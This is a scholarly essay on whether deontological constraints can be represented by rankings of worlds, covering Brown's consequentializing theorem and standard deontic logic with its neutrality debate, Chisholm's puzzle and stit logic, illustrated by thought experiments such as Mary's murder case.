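Brown's case of w₁ and w₂ is part of a general result about which moral theories a shared ranking can represent. His model contains only agents and possible worlds, and it ignores risk, so each act leads to exactly one world. A *choice situation* consists of an agent *i* and a finite, non-empty set *A* of worlds, one for each act available to *i*. A *rightness function* R maps *i* and *A* to R(*i*, *A*), the set of worlds in *A* that *i* can permissibly bring about. This set can be empty, in which case everything *i* could do is wrong.

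A theory of the good, for Brown, is a complete and transitive ranking of all worlds. R *maximizes* a ranking if, in every choice situation, the permissible worlds are exactly those that rank at least as high as every alternative. A moral theory is consequentialist if its rightness function maximizes exactly one such ranking. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: R(*i*, *A*) = R(*j*, *A*) for any agents *i* and *j*. Whoever faces the choice, the same worlds are permissible.
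- *No moral dilemmas*: R(*i*, *A*) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong in one situation, then *y* is wrong in every situation in which the same agent could also choose *x*.

Maximizing a single ranking satisfies all three. The ranking doesn't refer to agents, a finite set always has a top member, and if *x* is permissible where *y* is wrong, then *x* ranks higher than *y* wherever else they appear together.

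The converse is harder to prove. We start with one agent and rank world *x* at least as good as world *y* if the agent may choose *x* when *y* is the only alternative. This ranking is complete because in a choice between two worlds, at least one must be permissible.

To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose that *z* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *x*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then only *x* is permissible in a choice between *x* and *z*. Now let the agent choose among all three.

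1. By dominance, *z* is wrong, because *x* is available.
2. If *y* were permissible, dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*. But *z* is permissible there, so *y* must be wrong.
3. If *x* were permissible, then by the same reasoning *y* would be wrong in a choice between *x* and *y*. But *y* is permissible there, so *x* must be wrong.

That makes all three worlds wrong, which contradicts the ban on dilemmas. So the ranking is transitive.

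The ranking also fits choices among any number of worlds. If *x* is permissible in *A*, it must be permissible in a choice between itself and any other member of *A*, since otherwise dominance would make it wrong in *A*. So *x* is at the top of the ranking. If *x* is wrong in *A*, something else in *A* is permissible, and by dominance *x* is wrong in a choice between the two, so *x* is not at the top. Agent neutrality then extends the ranking to everyone else. Only one ranking works, because two different rankings must disagree about some pair of worlds, and R settles what is permissible in a choice between them.

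The theorem explains why a ranking is useful: it extends choices between pairs of worlds to every other set of alternatives. With ten worlds, for example, someone who has settled the 45 two-way choices can use the ranking to get the verdicts for the rest of the 1,023 non-empty sets.

Common-sense morality fails agent neutrality, since R(Mary, {w₁, w₂}) contains only w₂ and R(Sally, {w₁, w₂}) contains only w₁. But the proof uses agent neutrality only to move from one agent to all the others, so the other two conditions still guarantee exactly one complete ranking for each agent separately. Mary's constraint satisfies those two conditions. So does an absolute ban on murder, provided that she can always obey it. Her ranking then orders worlds first by how many murders she commits, with fewer being better, and uses everything else to break ties. This gives avoiding murder lexical priority, but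 the continuity axiom does not apply because there are no lotteries.

### Dilemmas, satisficing and options

Not every deontologist accepts that proviso. Suppose a theory prohibits every violation of a right, and recognizes so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one. In those situations R is empty, and no complete ranking can reproduce that. A ranking by number of violations would permit the option with the fewest, which the theory still counts as wrong.

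An incomplete ranking leaves room for dilemmas if morality requires an act at least as good as every alternative, but Brown thinks this is the wrong rule. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, and you later conclude that the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable. You have no complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the one you saw. Similarly, an act is one of the best if no alternative is better, and a consequentialist must permit it. If there are finitely many acts, at least one always meets this condition.

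Martin Peterson has suggested representing a dilemma as a cycle, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Something outranks each act, so all three are wrong. This requires giving up transitivity, which Brown builds into the idea of a ranking. It also fails for dilemmas with only two acts, because each act would have to outrank the other. Dreier doesn't try to represent dilemmas, because his thesis covers only plausible theories and he holds that a theory containing dilemmas isn't plausible. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but he regards whether they exist as a substantive moral question. Dreier's answer won't satisfy someone who wants a formalism that can state both sides of that question.

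Dominance excludes a different group of theories. Brown's clearest example is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act need only be good enough. Let an act be permissible if total welfare is at least 0.8 times as high as under every alternative, and consider two situations:

| World | Welfare | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | permissible | permissible |
| b | 80 | wrong | permissible |
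| c | 120 | permissible | not available |
| d | 60 | not available | wrong |

In the first situation the highest welfare is 120, so the cut-off is 96 and *b* falls short. In the second the highest is 100, so the cut-off is 80 and *b* just reaches it. Since *a* is permissible in both, dominance would require *b* to be wrong in both. So no ranking of worlds has this theory's permissible acts at the top. Yet the theory uses only welfare totals and a cut-off, which shows that a moral theory can be built on a ranking and still fail to be consequentialist in Brown's sense.

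Options cause a similar problem. In the painkiller case, you may keep two tablets that would relieve your own pain or give one each to two strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes Portmore's theory, which allows both by using two rankings. One ranking counts only benefits to other people. The other counts everyone's, with yours multiplied by ten. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. If relieving one person's pain has value 1, keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, and giving them away scores 2 and 2. Neither act ranks higher on both, so you may do either.

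Another possible act is giving one tablet to one stranger and throwing the other away, which scores 1 on both rankings. This is wrong when you could help both strangers, because giving both tablets away scores higher on both rankings. But it is permissible if your only alternative is keeping the tablets. Keeping the tablets is permissible in both cases, so the theory violates dominance, as Brown noted. The verdicts seem reasonable, though. Portmore can reply that his theory still judges acts by how outcomes rank, and that a consequentialist need not use only one ranking. However, options are harder than constraints to represent with a single utility function per agent.

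We could respond by letting the ranking depend on the alternatives as well as the agent and the time. Any theory without dilemmas would then fit, since we could make a new ranking for each situation with the permissible acts on top. But we could no longer infer anything about the other sets from the 45 two-way choices. A commenter on lukeprog's post made a similar complaint about a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent wants to do and 0 to everything else, calling the result "as true as it is irrelevant".

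Motives set a further limit on this kind of rewriting. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, as a virtuous customer would, but for different reasons. According to Hurley, Aristotelians and Kantians hold that the gangster, unlike the virtuous customer, performs a just act without acting justly. A ranking that ignores the agent's reasons misses this verdict, but one that includes them, Hurley argues, merely reproduces the original theory and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. That second objection shouldn't worry pragmatic consequentializers, who never wanted a substantive form of consequentialism. To capture the verdict, however, they must still count the agent's reasons as part of the outcome.

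### Does it matter if the ranking is unique?

Brown considers whether agent-relative rankings could be combined into one. Logicians use *centred worlds*, which are pairs of a world and a person, to capture thoughts such as "I have a beard" that are true for some people in a world and false for others. We could rank centred worlds by how few murders the person at the centre commits. Everyone would then maximize the same ranking, each with themselves at the centre, much as every runner in a race aims to win. Nathan Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, goes further, arguing that all moral theories, consequentialist or not, incorporate constraints by assessing states of affairs in this first-personal way.

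Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. Mary chooses only among worlds centred on Mary, and Sally only among worlds centred on Sally. Given any ranking that yields the right verdicts, we can move all of Mary's centred worlds above all of Sally's, or all of them below, without changing the order within each group. Everyone's permissible acts stay the same either way. So if a rightness function maximizes one ranking of centred worlds, it maximizes several.

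Uniqueness matters to Brown because he lets consequentializers define "the good" as the thing that ought to be maximized. Consequentialism is then false if nothing ought to be maximized, or if several things ought to be, just as phlogiston theory was false because there is no substance that fits the chemists' definition of phlogiston as what burning bodies release. On his view, people who believe in agent-relative constraints should hold that there is a different thing to maximize for each person. Dreier had hoped to spare defenders of common sense the embarrassment of claiming that we should sometimes do less good than we can. Brown answers that they can avoid that claim by denying that there is any such thing as *the* good.

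None of this is a problem for someone who just wants a usable representation. The rankings that Brown constructs differ only over comparisons between agents, such as "this world for Mary against that world for Sally", and nobody chooses between those. Each agent's own ranking is still unique. Decision theorists already accept something similar, since they can change the scale and zero point of a utility function without affecting any choice. The missing comparisons would matter if someone wanted to add up Mary's and Sally's rankings, as Harsanyi adds up utilities, but constraints don't require that.

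### Oddie and Milne's result

In *Act and value* (1991), published twenty years before Brown's work, Oddie and Milne proved a result that seems to contradict his. According to Nair, they assume finitely many agents and times and a possibly infinite set of worlds. At any world and time, each agent has finitely many acts, and each act has finitely many possible outcomes with definite probabilities. They then show that for any assignment of "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" to these acts, some way of valuing outcomes makes maximizing expected value give the same verdicts. The values are agent-neutral, so ordinary consequentialism seems able to accommodate constraints.

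The conflict with Brown depends on which choices are possible. Brown lets any agent face any finite set of worlds, and he admits that this is unrealistic. If the worlds open to Mary are never open to Sally, agent neutrality excludes nothing, and the case of w₁ and w₂ can't arise. According to Nair, Oddie and Milne deny that people in such cases can genuinely act. This is understandable, because if Mary's decision settles which of two complete worlds comes about, Sally seems to have nothing left to decide. Nair still finds the denial implausible.

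His main objection is that the proof shows only that *some* ordering delivers the verdicts, not that it orders outcomes by how good they are. Oddie and Milne's assumptions are so weak that "worse than" satisfies them as well as "better than" does, so their proof would also vindicate the absurd theory that one should always do what has the worst expected result. We still reject that theory, because it implies that you should punch John in the face unless doing so makes things better, and we know that punching him wouldn't.

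To show that constraints really do require a false account of what is good, Nair constructs a case in which the needed ranking is plainly unacceptable. Two strangers, A and B, have each hired three assassins to kill three people. They sit in separate rooms, each with a button that calls off some of the assassins. The number of murders each commits depends on who pushes:

| | B doesn't push | B pushes |
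|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't push** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
| **A pushes** | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, if A pushes, A commits one fewer murder and B commits two more. A is therefore in much the same position as Mary, and common sense requires A to push. The same goes for B. A shared ranking can match these verdicts only if the best of the four outcomes is the one in which both push, which has four murders, and the worst is the one in which neither pushes, which has two.

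Nair rules this out with a principle he calls Unanimity, on which one outcome is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Even A and B, who should care especially about the murders they themselves commit, ought to prefer that they each commit one murder rather than two. Unanimity is a claim about value rather than logic, so a consequentializer could reject it, but few people would want to defend the resulting ranking.

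Separate rankings for A and B avoid the absurdity but don't prevent the bad outcome. Suppose each person assigns −10 to each murder they commit and −1 to each murder the other commits. If B doesn't push, A scores pushing at −3 and not pushing at −11. If B does push, A scores pushing at −22 and not pushing at −30. So A pushes, B pushes for the same reason, and each ends up at −22 when both could have had −11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

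A pragmatic consequentializer may not care whether a ranking deserves the name "good", but should still avoid the shared ranking here. Suppose a bystander can disable both buttons, which would reduce murders from four to two. The shared ranking favors leaving the buttons alone, unless it gives special weight to her own act. On her own ranking, which assigns −1 to each murder by someone else, disabling the buttons scores −2 and leaving them scores −4.

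## Is standard deontic logic neutral between moral theories?

Rankings of outcomes capture Mary's constraint only if each agent has a separate ranking, and even then options and dilemmas cause problems. Deontic logic seems a more natural place to state a prohibition because its basic notion is duty. Most work in the field either builds on a system called standard deontic logic or reacts against it.

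### The system

The language is that of propositional logic with one extra symbol, O. If *p* is a sentence, O*p* means that it ought to be that *p*. Something is forbidden if its negation ought to be (O¬*p*), and permissible if it is not forbidden (¬O¬*p*). In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, the system keeps all of propositional logic and adds two axioms and a rule:

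- *Distribution*: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional ought to hold and its antecedent ought to hold, then its consequent ought to hold.
- *Consistency*: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something ought to be, its negation is not also something that ought to be.
- *Necessitation*: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

The semantics uses possible worlds. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. O*p* is true in a world if and only if *p* is true in every world that is ideal relative to it. Logicians also assume that every world has at least one ideal world. This makes the consistency axiom valid, since if O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* would be both true and false in that ideal world.

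Standard deontic logic contains no quantities, of welfare or anything else. Its language cannot express that one act is twice as wrong as another, or that an act has a 10% chance of being a murder, so there is nothing to add up or maximize.

Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, describes how rival moral theorists might interpret the ideal worlds. A consequentialist can take them to be the worlds with the most value, and a Kantian can take them to be the worlds in which people obey the categorical imperative. A contractualist might take them to be the worlds in which people follow the rules that nobody could reasonably reject. These readings make standard deontic logic look neutral, but Nair warns that their initial plausibility proves little, because the semantics has a structure that a moral theory may not fit.

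### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis is the claim that a logic of obligation should not rule out any serious moral theory. Suppose someone proposed a logic in which it could not be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Some Kantians think this lie is wrong. According to the neutrality thesis, that is enough reason to reject the logic, whether or not they are right.

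The thesis is appealing partly because of an analogy with predicate logic, which scientists with rival theories can all use. Classical predicate logic has a theorem that at least one thing exists. Nobody doubts this, but some philosophers think it shouldn't be a theorem, because scientists rather than logicians should find out what exists. Similarly, one might think that moral argument rather than logic should settle moral disputes.

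Another argument assumes that logical truths are true because of what words such as "ought" mean. If so, people who understand the words and think clearly should be disposed to accept these truths, or at least not to reject them. When competent, clear-headed philosophers argue against a supposed theorem, then, it probably isn't a logical truth.

Innala (2000) writes in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* that Bas van Fraassen stated the neutrality requirement most explicitly, in 1973. Van Fraassen was attacking the "axiological thesis", which holds that an act ought to be done if and only if some ranking of values makes it better overall. This thesis rules out unresolvable moral conflicts. Van Fraassen thought that belief in such conflicts was a tenable ethical position, so he concluded that deontic logic should not rest on the thesis.

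The neutrality objection differs from the "paradoxes" of deontic logic. In Alf Ross's paradox of 1941, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. People who raise the paradox think the implication is wrong, whereas someone who raises the neutrality objection can accept that a theorem is true and still object to calling it logic.

### The wedding invitation

Ross's paradox depends on inheritance, the principle that if *p* entails *q*, then O*p* entails O*q*. The proof is that if *p* entails *q*, then *p* → *q* is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and distribution gives O*p* → O*q*. Since "A and B" entails A, anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. Some moral philosophers deny this, though it seems harmless.

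Nair explains why with a case from Michael Zimmerman. A man's former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. It would be best if he went and behaved himself (a value of, say, 10), worse if he declined (2), and worst if he went and misbehaved (−5). He could easily behave, but if he accepted, he would in fact misbehave.

Possibilists think that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists look instead at what would happen. If he accepted, the outcome would be worth −5, and if he declined it would be worth 2, so they deny that he ought to accept. But if he accepted *and behaved*, the outcome would be worth 10, so they hold that he ought to accept and behave. In standard deontic logic, these two claims contradict each other.

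Standard act consequentialists compare the outcome of doing an act with the outcome of not doing it, which commits them to the actualist verdicts. They therefore can't adopt the system simply by taking the ideal worlds to be the best ones. This conflict between a logic of duty and consequentialism is a little surprising, because no deontological principle is at stake.

Other consequentialists avoid this difficulty. In Fred Feldman's theory, which Innala describes, agents ought to do whatever they do in the intrinsically best worlds still accessible to them. The guest has access to a world in which he accepts and behaves, so he ought to accept, and inheritance holds.

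Moral philosophers, starting with Holly Smith, have also developed a good defence of inheritance. If the guest would accept and behave as long as he now intended to, then his misbehaviour is up to him and gives him no excuse for declining, so he ought to accept. If he would misbehave whatever he now intended, then he can't accept and behave, in the relevant sense of "can", so it is not true that he ought to accept and behave. Inheritance holds in both cases. But this is a moral argument against actualism, and the logic excluded actualism before anyone made that argument.

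### Dilemmas

The consistency axiom excludes moral dilemmas. Suppose you have promised Jones that you will meet him now and promised Smith that you won't. If both promises bind you, you ought to meet Jones (O*j*) and ought not to meet him (O¬*j*), which contradicts the axiom. But people do make such promises under pressure, and the resulting conflict doesn't seem logically impossible.

Absolutists can face the same problem with two different prohibitions. Suppose a theory forbids all lying and all promise-breaking, and someone can keep a promise only by lying. Standard deontic logic combines the two prohibitions into an obligation to do neither. If every available world contains a lie or a broken promise, no available world can be ideal. The logic therefore excludes such theories as accounts of duty, whereas Brown's no-dilemmas condition excludes them from consequentialism.

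Innala doesn't think there are any real dilemmas. In an example of Sartre's, a young man must choose between fighting for Free France and staying with his sick mother. Innala thinks that if one choice is better, the man ought to make it, and if neither is, he ought to do one or the other. That is a reasonable view of Sartre's case, but it is hardly a truth of logic, and an absolutist may deny that the better choice is always permissible.

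Dropping the consistency axiom doesn't help much by itself. The rest of the system still combines O*p* and O¬*p* into O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*). Since a contradiction entails everything, O*q* follows by inheritance for any *q*, and a person who made two incompatible promises would be obligated to commit murder. Innala replies that we can attach a person and a time to each obligation. Everything would then be obligatory only for that person at that time, which Innala considers an apt description of someone who has no way to act morally. This isn't very convincing, because a person who made two incompatible promises still shouldn't murder anyone. A more promising approach is to restrict how obligations combine. Boylan's *Putting oughts together* (2023), for example, defends a principle that joins two "oughts" only when they are consistent.

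Even the rule of necessitation is not quite neutral. It makes every logical truth obligatory, so a nihilist who thinks that nothing is obligatory contradicts the system. Most logicians regard the rule as a technical convenience, and few have tried to defend it as a claim about morality.

### Mary's three duties

Let *m* be "Mary murders someone", and let *s* and *t* be the same for Sally and Tim. Common-sense morality forbids all three murders:

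1. O¬*m*
2. O¬*s*
3. O¬*t*

In Mary's case, Sally and Tim will both murder if she refrains. Suppose that this conditional is true in every ideal world as well:

4. O(¬*m* → (*s* ∧ *t*))

A contradiction follows in three steps:

5. O(*s* ∧ *t*), from 1 and 4 by distribution.
6. O*s*, from 5 by inheritance.
7. ¬O¬*s*, from 6 by consistency. This contradicts 2.

The semantics leads to the same result. The first three premises imply that an ideal world contains no murders. The fourth implies that an ideal world in which Mary refrains contains two. So there can be no ideal world, although the system requires one.

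Keeping only Mary's duty doesn't help, because her duty and the conditional are enough to imply that Sally and Tim ought to murder, as the fifth line shows. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, has a similar form. If it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed, then by inheritance it ought to be that Smith has been robbed.

If we instead keep Sally's and Tim's duties and drop Mary's, the conditional implies O*m*, that Mary ought to murder. These obligations are consistent, and someone who only wanted as few murders as possible would accept them.

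A defender of the logic can reject the fourth premise. Sally and Tim are able to refrain, so in an ideal world nobody murders anyone, and the three duties are consistent. This seems right as an account of how the world ought to be, but it doesn't help Mary, who needs to know what to do *given* that Sally and Tim won't refrain. Her problem never arises in the Kantian's ideal worlds, where everyone obeys the categorical imperative. To represent it, we have to hold Sally's and Tim's plans fixed and count as ideal only worlds that Mary can still bring about. The fourth premise is then true, and the contradiction returns.

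So an "ought" without an agent can represent all three duties only if we ignore the circumstances that make the case a test of constraints. The sentence *m* mentions Mary, but only as part of what ought not to happen, and O¬*m* doesn't make avoiding it her responsibility in particular. All three people share one set of ideal worlds, just as they would share one best outcome under a single ranking. The usual repair is to index "ought" to agents, which gives each person a separate set of ideal worlds.

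### Does a logic have to be neutral?

Innala concludes that no deontic logic can meet van Fraassen's requirement, and notes that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord reached a very similar conclusion in 1986 by examining what the theorems of deontic logic imply. Some systems differ in their theorems, which Innala calls strong non-neutrality. Others have the same theorems but use models that reflect different ethical theories, which Innala calls weak non-neutrality.

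Innala doesn't regard this as a defect peculiar to ethics. A logic of time that suits Newton's universe differs considerably from one that suits Einstein's, and it would be odd to demand one system that fits every tenable theory of time.

Trying to achieve neutrality by deleting every principle that some serious theorist rejects would leave little of standard deontic logic. Actualists reject inheritance, and some people reject consistency because they believe in moral dilemmas. Richard Routley and Val Plumwood even reject the rule that logically equivalent sentences are equally obligatory.

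Innala finds a similar problem with the proposal to read O*p* as a report that some authority has made *p* a duty. A legislature can enact contradictory laws, and it can enact one law without enacting a logically equivalent one. So hardly anything follows from the existence of a particular law, and the system risks collapsing into ordinary propositional logic. People could use such a logic to record their duties, but not to work out what else those duties require.

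One of Nair's two replies to the neutrality objection concedes that standard deontic logic is not logic in the strict sense, and treats it as a formal theory of obligation that we can study with a logician's methods. The theory then loses any special authority. Its supporters can point to its simplicity and explanatory power, but they have to answer moral philosophers who argue against its axioms.

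Nair's other reply is that even logic in the strict sense need not be neutral. Perhaps there are no truths that every competent and clear-headed person would accept. Logic would then be a very abstract theory of reality, and moral arguments would be part of the evidence for or against it. Nair favours this view but doesn't claim to have proved it.

These replies differ on what counts as logic, but they have much the same consequences for someone choosing a formalism. On either view, a logician cannot refute a believer in dilemmas just by citing the consistency axiom, and the believer cannot dismiss the axiom just because it is controversial. Anyone who adopts the axiom takes a side in a moral dispute and should have a moral argument for doing so.

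### Does the meaning of "ought" include a decision rule?

Linguists and philosophers of language have a parallel debate. Dowell recounts in *Deontic Modal Expressions* (2025) that they have spent some fifteen years re-examining Angelika Kratzer's standard semantics for words like "ought". In this semantics, context supplies a set of possible worlds and a ranking of them, and "you ought to do A" is true if you do A in all the best ones.

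Carr argues in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* that Kratzer's semantics builds a controversial rule for decisions under uncertainty into the meaning of "should". Suppose envelope C contains $9. Either A or B contains $10 and the other is empty, but you have no idea which. If all that matters is getting as much money as you can, you should take C. But you get $10 in the best worlds, so Kratzer's semantics implies that you should take A or B. Maximax, the rule that one should choose an act with the best possible outcome, implies the same. Nair finds this rule implicit in standard deontic logic.

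Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann revised the semantics so that it ranks options by what they guarantee. This gives the right answer, because C guarantees $9 and the other envelopes guarantee nothing. Carr objects that the revision replaces maximax with maximin, the rule that you should choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin, you would still have to take C if it contained only $1, or if you were 97% confident that the $10 was in A.

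Ranking worlds by expected winnings doesn't solve the problem either. If the $10 is in A, you should take A. But in Kratzer's semantics an "if"-clause removes worlds without changing how the remaining ones are ranked, so C would still rank highest. To solve this, Carr lets context supply a decision rule as well as the relevant information and values.

Cases like this may even be counterexamples to modus ponens. Suppose the $10 is in A. You should take A if the money is there, and it is there, yet given what you know, you should take C. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane concluded that modus ponens is invalid for ordinary "if" sentences, and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) discusses their argument. Modus ponens remains valid for the simpler conditional used in standard deontic logic, but that conditional may not capture what people mean by such sentences.

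Cariani (2016), in *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, replies to Carr that a semantics doesn't implement maximax just because it selects the best worlds. Critics need to find a coherent theory of what to do that the semantics rules out. Carr's envelope example seems to provide one. Someone who maximizes expected winnings will say that you should take C, that you should take A if the $10 is in A, and that you should take B if it is in B. Kratzer's semantics can't make all three claims true in the same context.

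Cariani uses a similar test against theories that define "should" in terms of expected value. Suppose you must take a red pill or a blue pill before a rescue mission. The red pill lets you save ten people if you have the "red gene" and none if you have the "blue gene", and the blue pill does the reverse. There is a 99% chance you have the red gene, so the expected number of people saved is 9.9 with the red pill and 0.1 with the blue. John, who believes in maximin, doesn't think you should take the red pill, because with either one you might save nobody. John is probably wrong, but he understands the word "should". If "should" were defined in terms of expected value, we would have to misdescribe his opinion.

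Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, also bases neutrality on what competent speakers know. A theory of meaning should assume only those claims about what people ought to do that all competent speakers accept, at least tacitly. This clearly excludes "You ought to perform the action with the best outcome." But safe assumptions are surprisingly hard to find. Even a principle that sounds trivial, that you ought to do something if you ought to do it whichever of two possibilities obtains, can cause trouble. It would imply that a smoker who enjoys cigarettes ought to smoke, because he may as well enjoy them whether or not he is going to get cancer.

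The usual solution is to apply the principle only when the possibilities are independent of the act, but decision theorists disagree about whether this means causal or evidential independence. A semantics that predicts which inferences people will find valid must therefore assume one or the other, and one that assumes neither may predict very little. Charlow tries to avoid this choice by having the semantics describe when a competent speaker *accepts* "ought" sentences, given a particular decision problem and decision theory, instead of when those sentences are true.

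The decision rules in Carr's semantics don't have to maximize anything. One example is a rule against violating any federal laws, whatever your information and values. A ban on murder could take the same form, and "Mary ought to refrain" could then be true without any assumption that her refraining has the best outcome.

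## Can obligation be defined without ranking possible worlds?

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones without ranking them, so it can't distinguish a world with one wrong act from a world with many. The difference matters once somebody has done wrong, because people who break one duty still have others. Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle about these remaining duties helped persuade many logicians to start ranking worlds.

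### Chisholm's puzzle

A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them so. In fact, he doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With *h* for "he helps" and *t* for "he tells them", a natural translation is:

1. O*h*
2. O(*h* → *t*)
3. ¬*h* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*h*

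The first two lines imply O*t* by distribution. The last two imply O¬*t*, and the consistency axiom doesn't allow both.

Moving the O in the third line to give O(¬*h* → ¬*t*) removes the contradiction, but the new line follows from O*h* by inheritance, since *h* entails ¬*h* → ¬*t*. O(¬*h* → *t*) follows in the same way, so neither formula determines whether *t* is obligatory for a man who has stayed at home. If we rewrite the second line as *h* → O*t*, it follows from ¬*h* alone. As van der Torre and Tan (2000) explain in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, the formalized sentences are either inconsistent or logically dependent.

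### Ranking the worlds

One answer is to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion instead of building it from O and "if". Let O(*B*/*A*) mean that *B* is obligatory given *A*. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that O(*B*/*A*) is true if and only if *B* holds in all the best worlds in which *A* holds, and David Lewis developed this account a few years later. An unconditional O*B* is true if *B* holds in all the best possible worlds.

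In his survey for the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems, Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021), Xavier Parent applies this account to Chisholm's case with four worlds. In the best world the man helps and tells his neighbours, and in the worst he tells them but doesn't help. The worlds in which he helps without telling them or does neither rank in between. The man ought to help, because he helps in the best world. Given that he helps, he ought to tell them, but given that he doesn't help, he ought not to tell them, because of the two worlds in which he doesn't help, the one where he keeps quiet is better.

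The solution works only because the logic blocks two inferences. We can't infer O¬*t* from O(¬*t*/¬*h*) and the fact that he doesn't help, and we can't infer O(*t*/¬*h*) from O*t*. So a man deciding whether to telephone his neighbours must first decide, without guidance from the logic, which facts to take as given.

James Forrester's 1984 example is closer to Mary's case. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. In standard deontic logic, once Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him gently. Since killing him gently entails killing him, it follows by inheritance that Smith ought to kill him. A ranking avoids this by placing worlds without a killing first, worlds with a gentle killing next and worlds with a violent killing last.

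Let *A* be the condition that either Mary murders and Sally and Tim don't, or Mary refrains and both of them do. The best worlds contain no murders, so all three people have an unconditional duty not to murder. Given *A*, Mary ought to murder if fewer murders are always better, but she ought to refrain if we use her own agent-relative ranking. Either way, the contradiction from standard deontic logic disappears. But on Mary's ranking, Sally and Tim both murder in all the best *A*-worlds, so given *A* it is obligatory that they murder.

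### How much of a utility ordering comes back?

The ranking assigns no numbers to worlds and doesn't cover lotteries, so the axioms of independence and continuity don't apply. It need not concern welfare either. But it brings back the idea that whatever holds in the best worlds is obligatory, along with some choices about how the ranking is structured.

One of these choices is whether the ranking must be complete. Suppose that the world where Sartre's young man fights for Free France and the world where he stays with his mother are incomparable. If a best world must be at least as good as every other, there is no best world here. Every sentence then holds vacuously in all the best worlds, so everything is obligatory. If a best world is one that no world is better than, both worlds qualify, and he ought to do one thing or the other. The second definition is clearly preferable here, but it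 has a drawback.

We would expect a permissible act to leave a person's other duties unchanged. Parent proves that this principle holds under the second definition if the ranking is complete and transitive, and he gives a counterexample for incomplete rankings. We can adapt the counterexample to Sartre's case. Suppose that staying home cheerfully is better than staying home glumly, and that fighting glumly is incomparable with both. The young man ought either to fight or to be cheerful, because staying home glumly is the only one of these worlds with a better alternative. Being glum is permissible, since he may fight glumly. But given that he is glum, no remaining world is better than staying home, so he no longer has a duty to fight or be cheerful.

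Parent also describes models that replace the ranking with a *selection function*, which takes a condition *A* and returns some of the *A*-worlds. *B* is obligatory given *A* if it holds in all the worlds returned. This definition doesn't mention a ranking, but the function may still determine one. Suppose the function always returns at least one world when *A* is possible. Suppose also that if some of the worlds returned for *A* satisfy *B*, then exactly those worlds are returned for "*A* and *B*". With finitely many worlds, each of which the language can describe, these conditions imply Brown's dominance condition and exclude dilemmas, so his proof recovers a complete and transitive ranking. Avoiding such a ranking therefore requires giving up one of the conditions.

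Other logicians keep the ranking but don't define obligation as what holds at the best worlds. On Lou Goble's theory, as Nair presents it, an act is obligatory if what would happen if you did it is better than what would happen if you didn't. This gives the actualist's verdicts about the wedding invitation. On Sven Ove Hansson's theory, something is obligatory if its negation ranks at or below a threshold, which Nair compares to satisficing consequentialism. Both theories reject inheritance, so they are real alternatives to the definition in terms of the best worlds.

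### What Mary sees to

The odd duty for Sally and Tim to murder arises because O(*B*/*A*) doesn't specify who has the duty. Stit logic adds an operator for agency, "the agent sees to it that". It represents time as a tree, with a single past and branching futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available acts divide the histories into groups, and the agent's choice of act narrows the possible histories to one group. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every history in the chosen group.

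The acts of different agents must also be independent, meaning that any combination of their choices at a moment is possible. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) states this as a formal condition. The condition rules out Brown's case if Mary and Sally both choose at the same moment between exactly two worlds, w₁ and w₂, because there would be no world in which Mary chooses w₁ and Sally chooses w₂.

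To satisfy this condition in Mary's original case, let Sally and Tim each choose whether to keep or abandon a plan to murder someone unless Mary does. The number of murders is then:

| | Both keep their plans | One does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mary murders** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mary refrains** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When Mary refrains, she sees to it that she doesn't murder anyone, but she doesn't see to it that Sally and Tim commit murder, because they can still abandon their plans. The contradiction in standard deontic logic depended on the premise that it ought to be that if Mary refrains, the other two murder. Her refraining doesn't guarantee that conditional, so a duty to refrain no longer implies a duty to bring about their murders. Sally and Tim can each have a duty not to murder too.

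This depends on the others still having a choice. If they have already planted bombs that only a murder by Mary can stop, her refraining guarantees the explosions, and a duty to refrain implies a duty to see to it that the bombs explode. No contradiction follows, because Sally's and Tim's duties are separate from Mary's, but the result still sounds wrong. In stit logic, an agent sees to everything her act guarantees, whether or not she intends it.

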